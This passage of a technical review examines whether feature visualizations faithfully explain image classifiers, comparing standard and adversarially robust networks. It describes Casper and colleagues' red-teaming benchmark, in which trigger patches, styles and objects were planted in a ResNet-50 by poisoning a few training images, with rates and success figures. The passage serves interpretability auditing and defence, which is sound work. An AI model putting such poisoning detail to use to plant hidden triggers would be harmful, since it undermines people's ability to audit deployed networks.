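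Part of this success comes directly from the penalty, which rewards similar activations in an early layer. A strong penalty gave excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers, so the agreement in later layers is more informative. Even for later layers, the search has a large advantage over one that starts from noise, because it starts from a correctly classified photograph of the class.

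*Feature Accentuation* also tested how well people could use these images. Participants saw two photographs that resembled the one being explained and chose which activated a GoogLeNet unit more strongly. They were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with the photograph that most activated the unit, and 50.3% with no explanation. The task was deliberately hard, but the small improvement suggests that an image can pass the activation check without helping people much to understand a unit.

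Both studies ran the check on a standard network. Repeating it on a robust network with plain gradient ascent would show whether the resulting pictures, which are easier to recognize, are also processed like photographs. Engstrom and colleagues' experiment with matched activations gives some reason to expect a better score.

### What a maximum says about other images

Geirhos and colleagues also ask whether any picture made by maximizing an activation could reliably explain a unit. Suppose the picture is perfect, so a viewer knows exactly which images give the highest and lowest activations and what those activations are. The viewer then tries to predict the activation on a new photograph.

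This information barely constrains a unit's activation on other images. For example, two units might both have an activation of 1 on the same picture of a dog and 0 on the same grey square, but on a photograph of grass one might have 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their visualizations would be identical, so a viewer who thought that grass mattered would be right about only one of them.

The theorem makes this general. Let $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest activations. Guessing halfway between them is never wrong by more than

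$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule for using the visualization can guarantee an error below a certain bound across all neural networks. For any rule and any network, another network has exactly the same visualization, but the rule's error for it on some image is at least that bound. The viewer can't be sure whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This holds even if the viewer knows that training minimized the network's error on a data set.

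The theorem describes the worst case, and it rules out only a guarantee that holds without further knowledge of the network. Trained networks may be much more regular than the worst case, and people in Borowski and colleagues' experiments predicted extreme activations far better than chance.

### Whether robust training supplies the missing condition

One possible condition is a limit on how quickly the activation can change. A function has a Lipschitz constant $L$ if

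$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for every pair of images. Geirhos and colleagues show that when $L$ is known and small enough, a visualization can reliably tell a viewer whether a new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. It still can't guarantee an accurate prediction of the activation itself.

Robust training sounds like a way to get a small $L$, but the distances involved are very different. Suppose a photograph differs from the visualization by 0.3 in a typical pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the distance between the two is about 116. If the activation ranges from 0 to 1, the viewer can be certain that the photograph's activation is above halfway only if

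$$L<\frac{0.5}{116}\approx0.0043.$$

Tsipras and colleagues displayed large perturbations for robust networks trained with a Euclidean budget of 1. Even perfect protection within that distance would guarantee nothing about an image 116 away. Adversarial training also doesn't provide a known value of $L$, and because it acts on the loss near training images, a hidden unit could still change quickly.

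Randomized smoothing supplies a known constant $L$, because the gradient of the averaged probability can't be longer than about $0.4/\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.5$, $L=0.8$, which is nearly 200 times the required 0.0043. Reducing $L$ to 0.0043 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 93 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would completely obscure the photograph.

Robust training therefore doesn't make networks meet the condition at realistic budgets. Its pictures may still be more faithful, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments. Geirhos and colleagues suggest either abandoning activation maximization or building networks with much stronger structure, such as more linear ones, and a better visualization prior does neither.

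### Planted features

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, put known features into a network and tested whether people could find them. They trained a ResNet-50 for two more epochs on ImageNet with a few altered examples, so that 12 triggers caused particular wrong answers. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

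| Kind of trigger | Example | Altered training images | Success on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | A smiley emoji makes any image a "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92% to 98% |
| Change of style | An elephant-skin texture makes any image "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82% to 100% |
| Natural object | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31% to 43% |

Casper and colleagues tested nine methods for synthesizing or selecting images that reveal a trigger. For each method, 100 people saw the ten best results and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the results of all nine methods together.

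Most of these features changed the network's answers so often that it had clearly learned them. Even so, no single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time. Feature visualizations with Fourier variables were among the worst and showed no convincing sign of success. No method succeeded in general with the style triggers.

For the same output neuron, the search gave much better results with a CPPN, a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position in the image. This was one of the most successful methods. Since the classifier and neuron were unchanged, the difference must come from how the search represents images. A viewer who saw only the Fourier picture would have missed a feature that the CPPN picture could reveal.

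The Fourier pictures that missed the triggers may still have been accurate, but they were incomplete. The bullfrog neuron still responds to bullfrogs, so a picture of one would be correct even though it would fail this test. A clear bullfrog with no sign of the emoji would mislead someone checking a network for hidden problems, because it would suggest that there was nothing to find.

Stronger priors did help in some cases. Two of the best methods used an image generator to make patches that cause the wrong answer when inserted into many different photographs. Casper and colleagues call these patches robust because they work under varied conditions; the term doesn't mean that the classifier is robust. Another successful method, SNAFUE, finds natural image patches that activate the network in a similar way to synthetic patches, then keeps those that most effectively cause wrong answers. This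 directly tests whether the recognizable object affects the network's answer.

The choice of triggers favours methods that use an image generator. Casper and colleagues deliberately used objects that most people would recognize, and image generators tend to produce such objects. That tendency could hide a trigger made of faint texture. Casper and colleagues warn that a synthetic image containing something recognizable may still affect a network through a hidden pattern.

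Combining all nine methods gave the best results overall, but the improvement over the best single method was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues suggest that different priors reveal different features, and they recommend using several methods together. This is sensible advice for standard networks, but it also means that one clear picture doesn't show what another prior would have revealed.

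Pictures of inner neurons were less helpful than pictures of the output neuron. Casper and colleagues made pictures of the ten neurons in the layer before the output that most increased the target class's score. They think the network recognizes a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that pictures of individual neurons also show much that is unrelated to the trigger. A smoother picture of each neuron would not solve this problem.

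The benchmark compares priors on a standard network, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training would make the triggers easier to find. Researchers could test this by planting the same patches in an adversarially trained network and making pictures without a prior. The patches should still work as triggers, because they are much larger changes than adversarial training usually covers. If a 64-by-64-pixel patch changes each colour value by 0.3, the change has a Euclidean size of about 33.

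Casper and colleagues also tested 16 methods that highlight parts of an existing image, using photographs that already contained a patch trigger. They compared the highlighted areas with the patch's true position. Most methods had trouble beating an edge detector, though the plain gradient did modestly better than it on average. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures how the score changes, beat it consistently. SmoothGrad is not among the methods they list.

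## Whether a robust network's pictures describe the standard network

Adversarial training also imposes a human preference, but it does so by changing the network's weights, so a clear picture of a robust network shows something that network does. The picture may still misrepresent the standard network that the robust one replaces. In the two-pattern row, the robust classifier's gradient is mostly the smooth wave, while the standard classifier's is mostly the alternating pattern. Whether real networks differ this much depends on how much standard networks rely on patterns that people can't read.

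### Training on patterns that people can't read

Ilyas and colleagues tried to separate readable patterns from unreadable ones by rebuilding the CIFAR-10 training images. For each image, they took an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in a robust network's last layer before the scores. They gave the result the original's label. A new network trained normally on these images, without attacks, was accurate on ordinary test images and somewhat robust. When they used a standard network to guide the adjustments, the rebuilt images mostly still looked like the unrelated photographs. A new network trained on those images was also accurate, but had almost no robustness. Matching a standard network's activations can therefore give images enough information to teach a new network the classes, even when people mostly see something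 else in them.

The experiment described earlier, with slightly altered images and wrong labels, removes the readable information more directly. It shifts the labels, so all photographs of one class get the same wrong label. Another version gives each photograph a random label. The table shows how well new networks classified the unaltered test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
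|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The visible object is almost useless for predicting a random label, and it is misleading when the labels are shifted. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns to recognize dogs by their ears will label the dogs in the test set as cats. The networks in the last row still did well, so the faint alterations must contain patterns that also predict the class in ordinary photographs.

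A further test with five architectures suggests that standard networks normally use such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained each architecture on the shifted-label images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often after ordinary training. This is the expected result if ordinary training leads different networks to the same unreadable patterns.

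Ilyas and colleagues use these results to object to SmoothGrad and other visualization priors, and to conclude that no explanation of such a network can be both faithful and meaningful to people. The weaker part of their argument is the assumption that a pattern people can't recognize in a picture has no readable description.

### Replies to the experiments

Gabriel Goh pointed out that the random-label images may still contain readable patterns. Altering an image to push it towards "cat" can make it very slightly more cat-like in ways that a robust network would also detect, and this slight correlation may be enough to learn from. Suppose each two-pattern row gets a random label and moves 0.5 towards that label along the standard classifier's gradient. This changes the amount of smooth wave by only 0.16 on average, while the amount varies by more than 1 between rows. With enough examples,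 a classifier that saw only the wave would still learn the correct direction and get 84% of the unaltered rows right. If the labels were shifted instead of random, it would learn the wrong direction and get 16% right.

Ilyas and colleagues report that Goh found this leakage could account for a small amount of the accuracy in the random-label experiment. The shifted-label result of 43.7% is therefore safer evidence, and it is still far above the 10% expected from guessing. Because of leakage, the 63.3% figure slightly overstates how much the prior hides in a regularized picture of a standard network.

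Another of Goh's objections would strengthen the case for regularized pictures much more. A feature can be useful and non-robust without containing any unreadable information about the label. For example, a unit might respond to the smooth wave plus a fine pattern unrelated to the class. The wave makes the unit predictive, and the fine pattern lets an attacker reverse it. The dense mixtures in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory are similar. A picture of the wave alone would leave out only noise. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such features, but argue that these can't explain the experiments, because a network trained on a useless pattern would only guess on the original test images. They also acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Evidently some non-robust patterns carry information about the label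 and others don't, and a clean picture doesn't show which kind the prior removed.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that unreadable patterns are often small parts of readable ones. For instance, a standard network might respond to the texture of a dog's nose, which predicts "dog" well but looks meaningless when an attacker adds it to a photograph of a cat. To test this, they trained networks on altered images with random or shifted labels, then measured their accuracy on images rebuilt from a robust network's activations. If the unreadable patterns were unrelated to the readable ones, the network trained on random labels should do no better than chance.

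The table shows their results for ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10. Each row after the first uses test images rebuilt from a different network, and $\epsilon$ is the Euclidean budget used to train that network. The robust network being tested has a budget of 1/2.

| Test images | Standard network | Robust network | Random-label network | Shifted-label network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.1% | 86.5% | 46.8% | 21.9% |
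| Rebuilt from a standard network | 58.3% | 9.9% | 38.8% | 31.8% |
| Rebuilt from a robust network, $\epsilon=1/16$ | 79.9% | 18.2% | 23.3% | 11.1% |
| Rebuilt from a robust network, $\epsilon=1/4$ | 75.1% | 70.5% | 22.1% | 12.8% |
| Rebuilt from a robust network, $\epsilon=1/2$ | 69.2% | 86.5% | 23.4% | 14.3% |
| Rebuilt from a robust network, $\epsilon=1$ | 56.3% | 70.0% | 21.4% | 13.2% |

The random-label network does better than guessing on every rebuilt set, though leakage may account for some of that. The shifted-label network gets only 11% to 14% on images rebuilt from robust networks. Springer and colleagues count even this as support, because the visible patterns push this network towards wrong answers and should take its score below 10%. Their results on small ImageNet photographs in nine classes are clearer, because the shifted-label network gets 22% to 24% and guessing gives about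 11%. In the first row, Springer and colleagues got 46.8% and 21.9%, where Ilyas and colleagues had got 63.3% and 43.7% in the original experiments, so the amount a network learns from the alterations depends heavily on how the experimenters make them and train on them.

If Springer and colleagues are right, a regularized picture of a standard network can show the right object but misrepresent what the network needs to recognize it. It might show a whole dog's face when the texture of the nose would be enough. This is a milder error than showing a dog when the network detects nothing dog-like, but it matters to anyone trying to predict which images the network will misclassify.

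A robust network's picture may show something the standard network can also use, while leaving out patterns that only the standard network responds to. The standard network correctly classifies 69.2% of the images rebuilt from the robust network with a budget of 1/2, so it responds to much of what that network uses. But the robust network does no better than chance on images rebuilt from a standard network. This asymmetry is much weaker on the small ImageNet photographs, where the robust network correctly classifies 44.1% of the images rebuilt from a standard network and another standard network correctly classifies 51.9%.

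Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether the unreadable patterns deserve to be called features. They built training images from the activations of standard and robust classifiers, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained new networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The others don't use labels: matching two altered copies of the same image, filling in missing patches, and removing noise with a diffusion model. They then trained a simple linear classifier on what each network had learned, and calculated

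$$\text{relative usefulness}=\frac{\text{accuracy after training on the rebuilt images}}{\text{accuracy after training on the original images}}.$$

On CIFAR-10, the images rebuilt from a robust classifier had a relative usefulness of at least 0.791 with every kind of training. Images rebuilt from a standard classifier scored as low as 0.307. On Tiny ImageNet, another set of small photographs, the standard classifier's images scored 0.645 with labels but 0.141 with the diffusion model. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same.

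Li and colleagues describe the unreadable patterns as shortcuts that belong to one way of learning. But their result doesn't make a picture that omits these shortcuts any more faithful to a classifier that relies on them. Training without labels also does little to reinforce a faint pattern that is mainly useful for predicting a label. The result does suggest that a regularized picture might be useful for showing the patterns in a standard network that other networks would also learn from photographs, while omitting those peculiar to training on labels.

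### Joining the two kinds of network

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) compares standard and robust networks using model stitching. This method takes the early layers of one network and the late layers of another, freezes both, and trains a simple connecting layer between them. If the combined network works well, the late layers can use what the early layers produce. Balogh and Jelasity reported in 2023 that standard and robust networks are similar by this measure.

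Passing the usual stitching test is weak evidence that a robust network's pictures are a good guide to a standard network, because the test is too easy to pass. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 images in which the colour of an added pixel revealed the class, and another on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The first network did barely better than chance on ordinary images, so the two clearly relied on different features. Their deep layers were still rated as highly similar by stitching.

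Their stricter test trains the connecting layer on metamers made for the first network instead of on photographs. The metamers preserve what the first network responds to but can lose anything else. If the second network depends on the lost information, the connecting layer learns from misleading examples and the combined network does badly on real photographs. In this test, the similarity between the pixel-reading network and the ordinary one fell to chance.

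The stricter test also revealed differences between standard and robust ResNet-18s that the usual test had missed. Pairs of robust networks were consistently more similar than pairs that included a standard network, even pairs of standard networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Athanasiadis and colleagues also found that robust networks were more similar to each other when they used other architectures and when they used ImageNet photographs in 100 classes. They acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of the true similarity between two networks, so the case for their test rests on its sensible results in examples like the coloured pixel.

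These results suggest that a robust network's picture describes other robust networks better than it describes a standard one. They are also evidence against using one standard network's picture to explain another, even if both have the same architecture and training images.

### Networks between standard and robust

A weakly robust network might be a better substitute if it gives clear pictures and stays close to the standard network. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks whose maximum change per pixel ranged from 1/255 to 8/255. Even the network trained at 1/255 had gradients that followed the object. Its accuracy on ordinary images was about 91%, the same as a standard network's, but fell to 4.5% under attacks of 8/255, so a clear gradient does not require strong robustness.

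A limit of 1/255 per pixel allows a Euclidean change of at most 0.22 on a CIFAR-10 image, which is close to the $\epsilon=1/4$ row in the table from Springer and colleagues. The standard network correctly classified 75.1% of the images rebuilt from that row's network, compared with 58.3% of those rebuilt from another standard network. By this measure, a weakly robust network is a better guide to a standard network than a strongly robust network or a second standard network is.

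A robust network is still a different network from the standard one. Aggarwal and colleagues also trained networks on photographs of house numbers and tested them on handwritten digits. The standard network and the robust network with a budget of 1/255 scored 94.7% and 95.4% on house numbers, but 54.0% and 76.0% on handwritten digits. Networks with similar test accuracy can evidently rely on different patterns, so similar accuracy doesn't show that one network's pictures describe the other.

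The finding that adversarial training did not lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 may not hold elsewhere either. Their standard network's accuracy of 90.9% is below the 94% to 95% that Springer and colleagues and Ilyas and colleagues report for standard networks on the same images, so adversarial training might have lowered the accuracy of a better-trained network. On photographs of 200 kinds of bird, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 78.7% with the smallest budget and to 70.0% with the largest. The smallest budget gave the best heat maps. A box drawn from the map matched the bird's true position in 77.9% of photographs, compared with 60.4% for the standard network and 69.9% for the largest budget.

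Other kinds of training aim at the gradient itself. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalized long gradients, much as Smilkov and colleagues had suggested for sharpening maps. If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, then for small changes

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\nabla_xL(x)^\top\delta\;\le\;L(x)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_xL(x)\|_1,$$

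where the last term adds up the absolute values of all the pixel derivatives. Making that sum small limits what a small attack can do, and it only requires the gradient on ordinary images. For Swin-B, a vision transformer, the method took about 63% of the time of adversarial training with three attack steps. It needs smooth units, though. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached only 16.9% accuracy with rectified linear units and 60.3% with a smooth alternative.

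The network trained with the penalty and the one trained with attacks had similar, image-like gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the correlation between a network's gradient map and the strength of the edges in the photograph was +0.56 for both robust networks and −0.45 for the standard one. So the standard network's largest derivatives tend to fall in flat areas, where the robust networks' derivatives are small. Anyone who used a robust network's map to explain a standard network's answer would often look at the wrong part of the photograph.

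They also trained a network to make its gradients follow edges, with no penalty on gradient length and no attacks. The regularizer acts on the gradient of a raw class score, and its target is the same edge picture whichever class it picks. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that a network could meet such a target by adding the same function to every class score, which would leave its answers unchanged. Training did change this network's answers, since its accuracy under attack rose from zero to 35.0%. But a shared function may still explain part of the effect. The gradient's correlation with edges was 0.61 for the raw score and only 0.39 for the loss, where a function common to all the scores cancels out. For the other networks, the two correlations were nearly equal. Training a network to produce a clear picture can therefore add clarity that doesn't reflect how the network makes its decisions.

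Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, gave each class its own target. Their training term rewards a gradient for pointing in the same direction as a chosen picture, and they tried several sources for that picture. The crudest was the difference between the current photograph and one arbitrary photograph of the class. The most principled came from a diffusion model:

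$$\nabla\log p(c\mid x_t)=\nabla\log p(x_t\mid c)-\nabla\log p(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is a noisy version of the image. The right-hand side is the direction that makes the image more typical of class $c$, minus the direction that makes it more typical of images in general.

Both sources made a ResNet-18 much more robust, even though it was never trained on attacked images. Under Euclidean attacks of size 0.5, it classified 46.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with the arbitrary photographs and 55.4% with the diffusion model, compared with zero for the standard network. Giving the alignment term more weight improved both the pictures and the robustness. These results are good evidence that clear gradients and robustness are closely connected. But the people training the network chose what its gradients should look like, so a viewer who sees a frog in one of them needs to know that the network was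 trained to produce it.

The table compares these methods. Aggarwal and colleagues used a ten-step PGD attack, while the results in the other rows are from AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks.

| Training method | Network and images | Accuracy with standard training | Accuracy with this method | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 1/255 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 91.0% | 34.3% at 4/255 |
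| Gradient penalty | Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.2% | 77.8% | 51.6% at 4/255 |
| Gradients aligned with edges | Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.2% | 76.8% | 35.0% at 4/255 |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.2% | 77.2% | 56.1% at 4/255 |
| Gradients aligned with a diffusion model | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 78.6% | 24.0% at 8/255 |

Most of these networks lost substantial accuracy, so they can't be the standard network with a cleaner gradient. Ganz and colleagues found one exception, a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, whose accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.8%. They attribute the gain to the alignment term preventing a flexible network from overfitting a small dataset.

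### What robustness costs on ImageNet

How much accuracy a network loses through full adversarial training depends on its architecture. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested pairs of publicly available networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Architecture | Standard | Robust | Difference | Robust network under attacks of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 64.0% | 12.4 points | 35.0% |
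| Swin-B | 84.8% | 76.9% | 8.0 points | 56.2% |
| Swin-L | 86.1% | 78.5% | 7.6 points | 59.6% |

The larger transformers lost less accuracy than the ResNet-50, and the robust Swin-L was more accurate than the standard ResNet-50. But the robust Swin-L still made about 55% more mistakes than the standard Swin-L, and the two must give different answers on at least 7.6% of the photographs. On those photographs, a picture from the robust network explains an answer that the standard network didn't give.

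### Auditing a network and choosing one

An auditor of a standard network already in use needs pictures made from that network's own weights. A separately trained robust network can suggest what to look for, but its pictures aren't evidence about the audited network. A copy of the audited network with some adversarial training added is probably a better source of suggestions, since Allen-Zhu and Li's theory implies that this training changes its units only a little. But the copy will lack some of the patterns the auditor is looking for, because the added training is meant to remove them.

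The plain gradient of the loss is accurate for the audited network near a given photograph, even if it is hard to read. Regularized pictures are easier to read, and the auditor can treat each recognizable pattern in them as a hypothesis. If a picture for "bullfrog" shows an emoji, the auditor can paste the emoji into ordinary photographs and see whether the network's answer changes. This tests the pattern on the audited network itself, whichever prior produced the picture. The test can't find a pattern that every picture left out, so the auditor should also measure accuracy under small attacks. When accuracy falls from 84% to zero, as it did for the standard Swin-B, changes that are too faint to see, and that no clean picture will have shown, can change the network's answers.

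Someone choosing which network to train has a better option: training a robust network and deploying it. Its plain gradients and feature visualizations are already fairly clear without a prior, and they describe the network that will make the decisions. The budget should be tested on the intended images, because 1/255 didn't reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, but even small losses may matter when the classes are as similar as species of bird. The pictures will still be incomplete. Attacks of 4/255 overturned more than a quarter of the robust Swin-B's correct answers, so that network also relies on some patterns that people can't see. If the loss of accuracy is unacceptable and the standard network is deployed instead, the robust network's pictures no longer describe the system in use, and its owner needs the auditor's methods.
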